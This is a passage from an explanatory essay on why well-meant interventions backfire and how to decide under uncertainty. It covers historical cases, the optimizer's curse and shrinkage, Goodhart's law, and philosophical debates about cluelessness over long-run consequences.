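People may fail in Tanaland because 50 variables are too many to keep in mind. Booth Sweeney and Sterman suspected a more basic problem, and tested whether people understand the parts that make up such systems. They gave short tasks to students at the MIT Sloan School of Management, more than half of whom had studied engineering, computing, mathematics or science.

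In one task, the students saw a graph of the water flowing into and out of a bathtub and had to draw the amount of water in the tub over time. Another version used a company's bank account. The tub started with 100 litres. For four seconds the tap added 75 litres a second while the drain removed 50, so the tub gained 25 × 4 = 100 litres. Then the flow from the tap dropped and the tub lost the same amount, and the cycle repeated. In a harder version, the inflow rose and fell steadily instead of switching between two levels.

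| What the drawing had to show | Correct, steady flows | Correct, changing inflow |
|---|---|---|
| Water rises when inflow exceeds outflow, and falls when it doesn't | about 80% | under 50% |
| Highest and lowest points at the right times | 86% | 40% |
| Right amount gained or lost in each interval | 63% | 37% |
| Average over all criteria | 77% | 48% |

Many students drew a water level with the same shape as the flow. One, who had a doctorate in physics, wrote down the correct equations and then drew a curve unrelated to them.

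The average score for the factory task was 41%. Production had to rise above orders to refill the warehouse, but only 44% of the students showed this, and 89% drew curves on which the number of units lost did not match the number replaced. The students had about ten minutes and no reward for doing well, and some may have been confused by the graphs rather than by accumulation. But the mistake matters wherever something accumulates. Someone who makes it could think that a population stops growing as soon as births start to fall, when it grows as long as births exceed deaths.

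### The campaign against sparrows

In 1955 farmers told Mao Zedong that sparrows were eating their grain. To increase the harvest and improve public health, Mao put sparrows on a list of four pests for China to eliminate, along with rats, flies and mosquitoes. In 1958 millions of people destroyed nests, shot sparrows with slingshots, and banged pots and pans to keep the birds in the air until they dropped from exhaustion. They killed about two billion sparrows in two years.

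Adult sparrows eat grain, but in spring and summer they also eat insects, which make up as much as 70–80% of their chicks' diet. Without the sparrows, locusts and other crop pests multiplied. A famine followed from 1959 to 1961 and killed between 16.5 and 45 million people.

Historians had long suspected that the campaign against sparrows contributed to the famine. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates by how much. China has no county-level sparrow counts from before the campaign, so the paper uses an ecological model to estimate how well each county suited the birds. Before the campaign, suitability made no difference to harvests. Afterwards, a one-standard-deviation increase in suitability was associated with a 5.3% larger fall in rice yields and an 8.7% larger fall in wheat yields. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to the pests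 that sparrows eat, did better in the counties that had lost the most sparrows.

The government made matters worse by raising its grain quotas in those same counties. Frank and colleagues take this as a sign that officials sincerely expected killing sparrows to increase the harvest. They attribute 19.6% of the fall in national crop yields, and nearly two million deaths, to the loss of the sparrows. Those deaths are roughly 4% to 12% of the famine's total, depending on which estimate of that total is right. The figures depend on a model of where sparrows lived, though the model's results agree with scientific data on bird numbers. The comparison still holds when they account for other policies of the period, such as the drive to produce steel.

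An article by VoxDev, a development economics publication, attributes the catastrophe to a failure to anticipate second-order effects. That was Mao's failure, not that of China's biologists. Zhu Xi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned that Frederick the Great had tried to get rid of Prussia's sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests, and had to import new birds. Zhu asked for more research before any decision. Mao went ahead anyway and gave up only in March 1960, after the academy sent him a detailed report on what sparrows eat. China reportedly had to import 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union.

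### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

Richard Clark Cabot, a physician in Massachusetts, was appalled by how many boys who had been through Boston's juvenile court offended again. In 1935 he founded a programme to help boys before they got into trouble. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Profile*, report that it included 506 underprivileged boys aged 5 to 13. The organisers matched boys in pairs and chose at random which boy in each pair would get help. For about five years from 1939, counsellors visited the chosen boys' families and arranged tutoring, medical care and summer camps, while the other boys received none of this help.

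The criminologist Joan McCord traced the men some thirty years after the programme ended. Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 had found no effect on crime, but *A thirty-year follow-up of treatment effects* (McCord, 1978) found harm, even though many of the men who had received help remembered it fondly. According to Northeastern University's summary, men in the treatment group were significantly more likely than the others to have committed two or more crimes, to have suffered from alcoholism, mental illness or heart trouble, and to have died before 35.

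McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, and some of the differences could be due to chance. In a later follow-up, Welsh's team found no lasting difference in mortality once the men had reached old age. The evidence of harm is therefore weaker than accounts of the study usually suggest, but there is no sign of the benefit Cabot expected.

Nobody is sure what caused the harm either. McCord suggested that the boys might have come to depend on outside help, or to expect more from life than they later got. *When Interventions Harm* (Dishion, McCord and Poulin, 1999) found that the damage was concentrated among boys who went to summer camp more than once, where they may have encouraged one another to misbehave. This explanation is plausible, but it came from looking through the data after the harm was known.

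Cabot does not seem to have ignored any warning. In *When Helping Hurts*, an episode of the podcast Freakonomics Radio, McCord's son Geoff Sayre-McCord says Cabot was convinced that what we now call mentoring worked, though he lacked the evidence. But Cabot did have a control group. Without one, the men's happy memories would have been the main evidence, and the programme would probably count as a success.

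### The tubewells of Bangladesh

In the 1970s many people in Bangladesh drank from ponds and rivers, and diarrhoeal diseases killed large numbers of children. UNICEF and the government promoted tubewells, narrow pipes that draw up groundwater, which has far fewer germs. Families liked them and installed millions more at their own expense.

Much of Bangladesh sits on sediment that rivers carried from the Himalayas, and this sediment contains arsenic. Where groundwater has little oxygen, iron minerals dissolve and release the arsenic attached to them. The water looks and tastes normal, and skin lesions and cancers take years to appear, so the wells seemed safe for a long time. Smith, Lingas and Rahman (2000), in *Contamination of Drinking-Water by Arsenic in Bangladesh*, called the contamination the largest poisoning of a population in history and estimated that 35 million to 77 million people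 were at risk. Argos and colleagues (2010) followed nearly 12,000 adults in one district and attributed about a fifth of the deaths among them to arsenic in well water.

When the first wells went in in Bangladesh, standard water tests did not cover arsenic, and nobody there appears to have warned of it. But researchers in Taiwan had linked arsenic in well water to skin cancer by 1968, so the general danger was known. In 1983, doctors across the border in West Bengal began finding people poisoned by arsenic from wells. Bangladesh did not confirm contamination in its own wells until 1993, and people kept drilling until then.

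Correcting the mistake also had unintended effects. Officials tested the wells and urged people to abandon those contaminated with arsenic. Buchmann, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water*, found that child deaths then rose in households that had reason to switch, apparently because their new sources, or the water they stored at home, contained more germs. If so, the wells had been protecting children from germs while exposing them to arsenic, and it is not obvious that Bangladesh would have been better off without the wells.

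### Smallpox, and a reason to distrust these stories

Some very large interventions go as planned. In 1967 the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign to eradicate smallpox, which was then infecting 10 to 15 million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. *Smallpox and Its Eradication* (Fenner et al., 1988) reports that the campaign cost about $300 million.

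Smallpox was unusually easy to target. It had no animal hosts, nearly everyone who caught it had visible symptoms, and one vaccination protected people for years. The campaign also adapted when mass vaccination alone was not stopping the disease everywhere, and teams began to look for outbreaks and vaccinate the people around each case. The WHO's malaria campaign, which began in 1955, was much less successful. Mosquitoes evolved resistance to the insecticide DDT, and the organisation gave up on global eradication in 1969.

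Even eradicating smallpox had a harmful side effect. It ended routine smallpox vaccination, which also protects against mpox, a related disease. Rimoin and colleagues (2010) found that mpox had become about twenty times as common in part of the Democratic Republic of Congo thirty years after vaccination stopped. This harm is real but tiny compared with the millions of deaths that the campaign prevented. The campaign's effects on population and politics over centuries are as hard to assess as those of the bed nets.

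In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman traced two centuries of arguments that an attempt to improve society will produce the opposite of what it aims at. He called this claim the perversity thesis. Critics used it against the French Revolution, then against universal suffrage, and then against the welfare state. Hirschman accepted that perverse effects occur, but he thought people assert them far more often than they demonstrate them, because the argument is simple and lets a critic oppose a policy without opposing its aims. He also noticed that the same critics often say reform changes nothing, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it does terrible damage.

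Hirschman's objection has some force against anyone who infers from a few disasters that benevolent action usually backfires. It is weaker against the cases above, where researchers compared counties or randomly chosen groups instead of relying on a general suspicion of reform. It also gives some reason for caution about forecasts, because a confident claim that a reform will backfire is itself a forecast about a complex system.

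### How often do programmes do harm?

Writers who collect cases of well-meant programmes doing harm select them for the harm. If 30 out of 1,000 programmes do harm, those 30 are enough to fill a thick book, and its readers will learn nothing about the other 970. Many harms also never get into such a book because nobody measures them. The sample therefore makes some harms seem more common than they are and leaves out others.

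A better method is to count the results of every evaluated programme in a field. Welsh and Rocque (2014), in *When Crime Prevention Harms*, examined systematic reviews covering 574 tests of crime-prevention programmes and found harmful effects in 22, or about 4%. In education, the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy (2013) examined 90 interventions that the US Institute of Education Sciences had tested in randomised trials, and found that 11 had positive effects and 79 had weak effects or none. Results in medicine are somewhat better. Djulbegovic and colleagues (2012), in *New Treatments Compared to Established Treatments in Randomized Trials*, found that new treatments are better than established ones slightly more than half the time.

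By these counts, well-meant programmes fail to help far more often than they do harm. But evaluators study programmes that somebody was willing to test, and they mostly measure the intended outcome within a few years. They would have recorded the first two follow-ups of Cabot's boys as "no effect", and early on they would probably have tested the tubewells for germs. The 4% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often programmes do harm over several decades, and nobody has a good estimate of that rate.

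### Which harms could anyone have foreseen?

Only harms that nobody could have predicted show that foresight is limited. The damage to the ozone layer is the clearest example, because in 1930 nobody understood the chemistry. Cabot's programme is probably another, since there was little evidence about mentoring in the 1930s.

Before China's sparrow campaign began, Chinese scientists knew how killing sparrows could harm crops and had a historical precedent. Mao had heard from them, but their knowledge did not guide his decision. Frank and colleagues note that after 1978 China's leaders moved away from mass campaigns and began testing policies gradually. A trial of the sparrow campaign in one province would have sacrificed some grain but might have revealed the problem within a season or two.

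The front-sleeping advice and the tubewells fall in between. The relevant facts were in print, but the people giving the advice or drilling the wells had not put them together. The first wells were perhaps a forgivable mistake, given how many children were dying from dirty water. It is harder to excuse the ten years after doctors in West Bengal began to find poisoned patients.

Hindsight makes these judgements look easier than they were. Almost every large project has critics who predict disaster, and most of them are wrong. When Edward Jenner introduced smallpox vaccination, using material from cowpox sores, opponents warned that it would make people resemble cattle. An agent that gave in to every warning would never have eradicated smallpox. Zhu Xi's warning deserved more attention than theirs because he explained how the harm would happen, pointed to a place where it already had, and asked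 only for more research first.

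## Why does the option that looks best tend to disappoint?

Forecasters of social science experiments expect larger effects than researchers find. But an agent without this bias will still tend to overrate whatever it chooses. Suppose a donor estimates how many lives each of several charities would save, and the errors average to zero. A charity can rank first because it is very good or because the donor overestimated it, and often both are true. The highest estimate is therefore too high on average. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

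An option's "true value" here is the expected value that an analyst with unlimited time, money and computing power would calculate. A better analysis could therefore have revealed the overestimate before the donor gave anything, which makes the curse different from bad luck.

### A short proof

Ben-Haim (2019) proves the result in a few lines in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Let V be an option's estimated value and μ its true value. The "top" option has the highest V, and the "best" option has the highest μ.

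1. V(top) ≥ V(best), because no option has a higher estimate than the top one.
2. μ(top) ≤ μ(best), because no option has a higher true value than the best one.
3. Therefore V(top) − μ(top) ≥ V(best) − μ(best).

The right-hand side of line 3 is the error in the estimate of one particular option, and this error averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. The left-hand side is the amount by which the agent overestimates the option it chooses, so it must average zero or more. This average is above zero whenever errors can push another option ahead of the best one.

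### How large the effect is

The table gives the average overestimate when all the options have the same true value and their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The unit is the standard deviation of the errors, which measures their typical size.

| Number of options | Average overestimate of the top one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
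| 100 | 2.51 |

If ten charities are equally good and the error in each estimate of lives saved has a standard deviation of 100, the top-ranked charity will seem, on average, to save 154 more lives than it does. Considering more options makes the overestimate larger, though each extra option adds less than the one before.

The effect shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the value of its choice by 0.54 standard deviations. With gaps of two standard deviations, it picks the best one 92% of the time and the overestimate falls to 0.21. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their original paper, which had greatly understated the effect.

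Auction bidders face a similar problem, the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. Something similar can happen when any one of several well-meaning agents can act alone, because the most optimistic agent is the most likely to act.

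### When the curse leads to worse choices

An agent can overestimate an option and still be right to choose it. In *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the problem is the optimistic valuation rather than the decision. If all the estimates are equally noisy and the agent has no other reason to favour any option, the one with the highest estimate is still the best bet.

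The valuation matters, however, when the agent compares its top option with doing nothing. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best correction depends on whether the agent aims to choose well or to value its choice accurately. Gelman's example is a plan that involves later decisions. If the planner values each decision at the estimate for its best-looking option, the whole plan will look better than it is. Long-run paths involve many later decisions, so they are especially exposed to this mistake.

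Picking the option with the highest estimate leads to worse choices when some estimates are much noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator comparing 30 programmes, whose true effects all came from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for the 15 "grounded" programmes and 200 for the 15 "speculative" ones. A speculative programme had the highest estimate 93% of the time, but the grounded programme with the highest estimate was usually the better choice. Always picking the top grounded programme saved nearly twice as many lives as always picking the top programme overall.

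Estimates of distant effects are usually much noisier than estimates of near ones, so an agent that ranks options by their raw estimates will tend to favour long-run options even if they are no better.

### Shrinking the estimates

The standard correction is to trust noisier estimates less. In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The website BeerAdvocate handled the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. The same formula would lower the first restaurant's rating to 3.97 and the second's only to 4.70.

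Smith and Winkler do this with a prior, a probability distribution that represents what the agent believed about an option's value before making the estimate. If the prior and the errors are both normal, the adjusted value is a weighted average:

adjusted value = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean

α = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + noise variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. The prior variance measures how much the options' true values differ, and the noise variance measures how large the errors are.

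Suppose the prior mean is 0 and the prior variance is 1. A near-term option has an estimate of 10 and a noise variance of 1, so α is 1/2 and the adjusted value is 5. A long-run option has an estimate of 30 but a noise variance of 9, so α is 1/10 and the adjusted value is 3. The long-run option looked three times as good, but it is worse after the adjustment.

If the prior is right, this removes the curse completely. The adjusted value is what the agent should expect the true value to be, given all its estimates. Picking the highest adjusted value uses no information beyond those estimates, so it introduces no new bias. With the adjustment, the evaluator in titotal's simulation picked a grounded programme 90% of the time and chose correctly between the top grounded programme and the top speculative one 75% of the time, up from about 30%.

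GiveWell concludes, more radically, that the larger an extravagant claim is, the less it should move the agent. Suppose someone estimates an action's value at X, but so roughly that the error's standard deviation is also X. With a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1, and a claim of 100 about 0.01. This result depends on the errors growing in proportion to the claim and on a normal prior, which treats very large true values as almost impossible.

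### When the repair fails

The result of shrinkage can depend heavily on which prior the agent picks. In the example above, both options had a prior variance of 1. But the true values of long-run options may vary more than those of near-term ones, since some long-run options could affect many more people. If their true values are spread three times as widely, their prior variance is 9, α rises to 1/2, and the long-run option's adjusted value is 15, well above the near-term option's 5. An agent whose credal set includes both priors can't say which option is better.

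When there are many similar options, the agent can estimate the prior from the data. If it knows the typical size of its errors, it can subtract their variance from the variance of the estimates to get the variance of the true values. This might work for a hundred medical treatments tested in similar trials. But titotal notes that when the data are good enough to measure the errors, the errors are usually small anyway.

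For new or unusual causes, it is unclear which options count as similar. GiveWell asks whether the prior for a charity that treats children for parasitic worms should be the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity of any kind, and adds that nobody has these figures. Karnofsky relies on intuition, which he thinks draws on more information than he could put into a formula. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, objects that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution" and that calling such a judgement Bayesian makes it sound more rigorous than it is. The objection seems right, but it leaves the agent with a known bias and no exact way to correct it. Ignoring the bias means assuming that the estimates contain no noise, which is worse than a rough correction.

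Too strong a prior is also a mistake. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) finds that when true effects are larger than the prior assumes, the standard correction shrinks the estimates too much. An agent that expected every project to achieve very little would have dismissed smallpox eradication. Karnofsky himself, replying to the critical essay *Bayesian adjustment does not defeat existential risk charity*, agreed that the possibility of a vast benefit neither rules out a cause nor shows that it is good.

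Errors can also be shared between options. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the agent overestimates its choice by half a unit on average. If both estimates always have the same error, the average overestimate is zero, and an agent that shrinks its estimates as if the errors were independent will overcorrect. But if every long-run estimate depends on the same guess about how long civilisation will last, a wrong guess distorts all of them, and comparing the estimates will not reveal the mistake. Such mistakes may balance out over many separate decisions, but they cannot for an agent that makes only one.

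Finally, the formula assumes normal distributions. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are much more common than in a normal one. The formula will shrink an extreme estimate too much if the true values are heavy-tailed, because the estimate might well be accurate, and too little if the errors are heavy-tailed, because the estimate is probably a mistake.

Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show in *When More Selection is Worse* how much heavy-tailed errors can matter. They simulated 50 firms, each with high or low skill and a fixed amount of luck. Every period, they replaced the worst-performing tenth with new firms, of which on average half had high skill. When luck was normally distributed, the share of skilled firms kept rising. When it was heavy-tailed, the share rose at first and then fell back towards 50%, because the firms that survived longest were mostly the extremely lucky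 ones. Selection worked well with both kinds of luck if each firm's luck changed every period. An agent can benefit in the same way by testing an option repeatedly, but it can't run fresh tests of effects a century away.

Under deep uncertainty, all three problems are likely. The agent doesn't know the prior, its estimates depend on the same disputed model, and it has too few observations to tell how heavy the tails are.

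### Goodhart's law

An agent often can't estimate the good directly, so it pursues something it can measure. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Under the optimizer's curse, an agent estimates the right thing with random errors, so more careful research helps. Goodhart's law can apply even when the agent measures perfectly, because it is measuring the wrong thing. A perfect count of the germs in Bangladesh's tubewells, for instance, would not have revealed the arsenic.

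The mathematics is similar, however. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the measure as the sum of the true goal and a discrepancy. Selecting for a high score therefore favours both a high goal value and a large positive discrepancy. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the goal's expected share of a high score is the variance of the goal divided by the sum of the two variances, the same fraction as α. The agent gets less than the score indicates, but a higher score still means a better result on average.

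El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that if the discrepancy has heavier tails than the goal, a higher score can go with a worse result beyond some point. As a rough guide for such cases, they suggest that an agent whose measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal should be no more selective than taking about the top half of the options. A correlation of 0.99 would allow it to choose from the top 14%, and choosing from the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give an example in which the largest discrepancies tend to occur where the goal's value is lowest. In one version, doubling the minimum score that the agent accepts cuts the expected value of the goal to a quarter.

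### Optimising less hard

If extreme scores are untrustworthy, one response is to stop short of the maximum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for a principled limit on how hard developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes AI agents that usually favour higher-scoring actions but don't always take the highest-scoring one. A number in the formula sets how strong this preference is, from choosing at random to always choosing the maximum.

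A simpler rule is to pick at random from the top tenth of the options. Suppose one of a hundred options would be disastrous but happens to get the highest score. An agent that maximises will always choose it, while one that follows this rule will choose it one time in ten.

An agent that picks at random from its highest-scoring options often passes over better ones. If there are a hundred options, true values and errors are both normally distributed, and the estimates are equally noisy, picking at random from the top ten improves on an average option by about 30% less than taking the top one does. Random picking also offers little protection if most of the high-scoring options are dangerous. Settling for an option that does acceptably well across many futures is a different kind of restraint, since it doesn't rely on a single score.

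An agent with the right prior would have no reason to limit its optimisation, because the option with the highest adjusted value would already be its best choice. Limiting optimisation can protect against errors that the agent can't model, but how much to limit it depends on how heavy-tailed those errors are, which the agent usually doesn't know.

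## Can the distant effects of a choice be ignored?

An agent has to make an estimate before it can correct it for noise, and for effects centuries away it seldom knows how noisy that estimate is. A benevolent agent cares about everyone its choice affects, including people born in the year 3000, so it can't ignore distant effects just because they are hard to think about. Choosing only by the effects it can foresee, as most people do, would be simpler, but the agent needs some reason to believe that leaving out the rest won't usually change which option is best.

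### Do effects fade away?

Distant effects would be safe to ignore if they became tiny. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore suggested that an action first makes a prominent difference to a small area, and later only trifling differences to a wide one. He mostly argued that something like this must be true if our moral judgements are even to be probable, which does not show that it is true. J. J. C. Smart was more confident, writing in 1973 that remote consequences "rapidly approximate to zero like the furthermost ripples on a pond".

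Greaves replies with the case of someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. Both of them then make the rest of their way home at slightly different times than they otherwise would have, and they delay or speed up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day. A typical ejaculation contains about 200 million sperm (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019, *The Paralysis Argument*), so even a tiny change in timing is likely to mean that a different sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, whose actions alter the timing of other conceptions. The number of people who owe their existence to that act of kindness grows with each generation.

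Not every small act will change a conception the same day, and MacAskill and Mogensen accept that a single drive to the supermarket might not. But the drive also slightly changes the later days of everyone it delayed, so it will probably change a conception eventually.

Even a small difference in distant effects is enough to matter, because one extra fatal accident in the next three centuries would outweigh the benefit of a safe crossing. A defender of Moore could say that a town will have much the same number of doctors and drunk drivers whichever children are born there, but that may be true and still leave room for such a difference.

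### Do good and bad effects cancel out?

Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to argue that the good and bad later effects of a choice may not cancel out, even if both are large. Suppose that each later effect is independent and equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. The total is zero on average, but its expected distance from zero grows with the number of effects. For a large number of effects n, that distance is about √(2n/π).

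| Number of effects | Expected size of the total | Size per effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 0.008 |
| 1,000,000 | 798 | 0.0008 |

Cancellation may sound plausible because the average effect, shown in the last column, shrinks towards zero, much as the average of many die rolls settles near 3.5. But the total is what matters to the people affected, and it grows with the square root of the number of effects.

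Suppose that helping an old lady is worth one unit and has 10,000 later effects, each independently as likely to add one unit as to subtract one. The chance that these effects cancel exactly is 0.8%. Otherwise they add up to at least two units in one direction or the other, so they outweigh the help if they are bad overall. Helping therefore has a 50.4% chance of turning out better than not helping. Greaves uses this reasoning to claim that nobody can be much more than 50% confident in such comparisons.

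The things one person does over a lifetime tend to be connected, so their effects are not independent. If those effects mostly push the same way, the total will usually be even larger than if they were independent.

### Lenman's objection and Greaves's answer

James Lenman drew a sceptical conclusion from facts like these in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). He imagined a bandit in southern Germany around 100 BC who spares a pregnant woman on a compassionate whim. She turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Consequentialism is the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong. Lenman argued that if it is correct, we have almost no idea which acts are right, because the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total.

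Lenman held that an agent should ordinarily not treat unforeseeable effects as a moral concern at all. MacAskill and Mogensen object that nobody can draw a sensible line between foreseeable and unforeseeable effects. Suppose an agent may ignore any effect whose probability is below some threshold. Pressing a button brings the agent a modest benefit and has a chance, just below the threshold, of killing one person. The agent then learns that the button has the same chance of killing a million people instead. The rule still lets it press the button, but obviously it should reconsider. If the threshold falls as the stakes rise, the rule starts to resemble weighing outcomes by their probability, and distant effects count again.

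Greaves counts distant effects but argues that many of them make no difference to expected value. We can tell a story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, and an equally plausible one in which *not* helping her does. If the agent has the same credence in both, they contribute nothing to the difference in expected value between the two acts. In the example with 10,000 later effects, helping is still worth one unit in expectation, even though the actual total will probably be dozens of units away from that.

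This depends on the principle of indifference, which requires equal credence in possibilities when the evidence doesn't support one more than another. If you know only that someone is about to flip a coin, your credence in heads should be ½.

In its unrestricted form, the principle leads to contradictions because we can divide up the possibilities in more than one way. Philosophers call this the problem of multiple partitions. Greaves gives the example of a book that someone is about to take from a shelf. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the principle gives red a credence of ½. If they are the various colours, red gets a much smaller credence, which also depends on whether turquoise counts as a separate colour.

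Spreading credence evenly works even worse for quantities that vary continuously. Suppose a driver covers 100 kilometres at an unknown steady speed between 50 and 100 kilometres an hour. Spreading credence evenly over the speeds gives a ½ chance that the speed was above 75. But the trip took between one and two hours, and spreading credence evenly over the times gives only a ⅓ chance that the speed was above 75.

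Lenman and many other philosophers concluded that we should abandon the principle. Greaves thinks this goes too far. To work out how likely a patient is to have a disease after a positive test, we need a starting probability, and she argues that the usual choice of a "flat" one relies on a form of indifference. She thinks some restricted version of the principle must be correct, and that it clearly applies to the road crossing because every story there has an exact counterpart. She admits that nobody yet knows how to state the restriction.

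An online essay that shares Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, tries to avoid any such principle. It argues that the possibility of a future Hitler is no reason to revise an estimate unless someone shows that one act makes it more likely than the other does. This shifts the burden of proof, but an agent who follows it still behaves as if the two stories were equally likely.

Greaves's answer seems right for the road crossing, but it less clearly applies to Lenman's bandit. Sparing Angie probably adds descendants as well as changing which people exist, and there is no equally plausible story in which killing her adds descendants.

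### Simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves uses "simple cluelessness" for cases like the road crossing, where the unknown effects are symmetrical. "Complex cluelessness" is her term for a choice between two acts that meets three conditions:

1. There are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one act would systematically tend to be substantially better.
2. There are also some reasons to think this of the other act.
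3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Donating bed nets meets all three conditions because of its effects on population. Greaves also cites Emily Clough's suggestion that when foreign donors pay directly for health services, governments may provide less and citizens may demand less from them. There is no corresponding reason to think that refusing to donate would weaken the government in the same way. The principle of indifference doesn't help here, because no plausible principle requires equal credence in a claim and its denial whenever the arguments are inconclusive. Greaves then explores models of complex cluelessness that use credal sets.

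The three conditions also fit many ordinary decisions, such as whether a government should raise taxes to pay for schools or whether a couple should have children. Greaves notes that people usually make these decisions without much distress. She leaves open whether donors worry too much or whether the three conditions fail to capture what bothers them. How people feel hardly matters to the question of reliability, though, because a couple can be calm about a choice they have no good way to assess.

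Yim (2019) argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that the simple cases turn out to be complex ones. The old lady might tell her grandchildren about the stranger who helped her, and they might grow up more charitable and give to causes like bed nets. Helping her cross the road would then involve the same uncertainty about population as those donations. There is no equally plausible story in which leaving her at the kerb makes her grandchildren more generous.

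One reply is that such a tendency is too weak to matter. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, accepts that helping the old lady changes some probabilities, such as the chance of befriending her. He therefore counts a case as simple if there is no reason to expect *substantially* better unforeseeable effects from either act. This repair is sensible, but it makes the distinction a matter of degree, and nobody can say with confidence that a slight push towards generosity that is negligible over a week will stay negligible over a thousand years.

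Friederich thinks that when we can ignore an effect, the reason is usually how it comes about. A causal link is "insensitive" if it would hold in a wide range of circumstances and "sensitive" if small changes would break it. For example, flicking a switch turns on a lamp whatever the weather. By contrast, stopping to help someone leads to the birth of a particular child only because countless other things happen exactly as they do, and it is arbitrary to single out the help as *the* cause. Friederich holds that agents can set aside sensitive effects like this one. Insensitive effects are harder to dismiss, but people can study them because they recur.

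He applies this to the bed nets. Writers in 1948 and 1968 warned that growing populations would bring ecological collapse. Since then, life expectancy has risen, child mortality has fallen, and catastrophes on the predicted scale have not happened. GiveWell also examined four possible side effects of the nets: insecticide-resistant mosquitoes, damage to local markets, unequal treatment within communities, and the loss of skilled workers to less urgent jobs. It judged none of them likely to outweigh the benefits.

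This reduces the donor's ignorance, but by less than Friederich suggests. All four side effects would show up within years or decades. The absence of a collapse since 1948 is evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but weak evidence about the effects of a larger population in three hundred years.

### The paralysis argument

Many people think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, and that a harm one does counts for more than an equal benefit one provides. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that distant effects cause even more trouble for these people than for consequentialists.

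"The Paralysis Argument" describes a pair of enchanted dice. If you roll them, you get a dollar, but you also save a life if the roll is below average and kill someone otherwise. Someone who thinks it worse to kill than to fail to save should refuse to roll. But leaving the house is much like rolling the dice many times, because every trip changes who is born, who drives, and who dies on the road.

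Greaves's cancellation no longer works if harms and benefits have different weights. Suppose that driving to the supermarket will cause 1,000 deaths over the coming centuries and prevent 1,000 others. For a consequentialist, these effects sum to zero. If deaths that the driver causes count double, the total is −1,000, which far outweighs the benefit of the trip. Just as many people might die if the driver stayed at home, but those deaths would not count double because the driver would only be allowing them. On this view, the agent should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen regard this conclusion as absurd and take it as a sign that something is wrong with the premises.

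An obvious objection is that most of the later harms come about through other people's free choices. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that an arms trader ought to refuse to sell weapons to a murderous dictator, even though the dictator does the killing and would have bought the weapons elsewhere anyway. The forum post *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism* replies that we blame the trader but don't consider blaming every supply chain that made a murder possible. On this view, causing an outcome takes more than being necessary for it, so your mother's school teacher did not cause your birth, even if you would not exist without that teacher. Friederich's distinction could support a similar answer, since the trader's contribution to the killing is far less sensitive to circumstances than a driver's contribution to a death in the year 2300.

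It is also doubtful that sitting still counts as merely allowing things to happen. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you stay there until they suffocate, you have not simply let them die. MacAskill and Mogensen aren't certain their argument implies that we must stay still, but they think that if it doesn't, it implies something nearly as unappealing, such as that we must never make plans.

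Another reply starts from the fact that a trip to the supermarket does not raise any particular person's risk of harm, since everyone, living or future, is as likely to gain from its distant effects as to lose. Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, explores the view that when an act increases nobody's prior risk of harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. On this view, the distant harms the trip might cause weigh no more than those that staying home might allow, so the constraint against doing harm no longer leads to paralysis.

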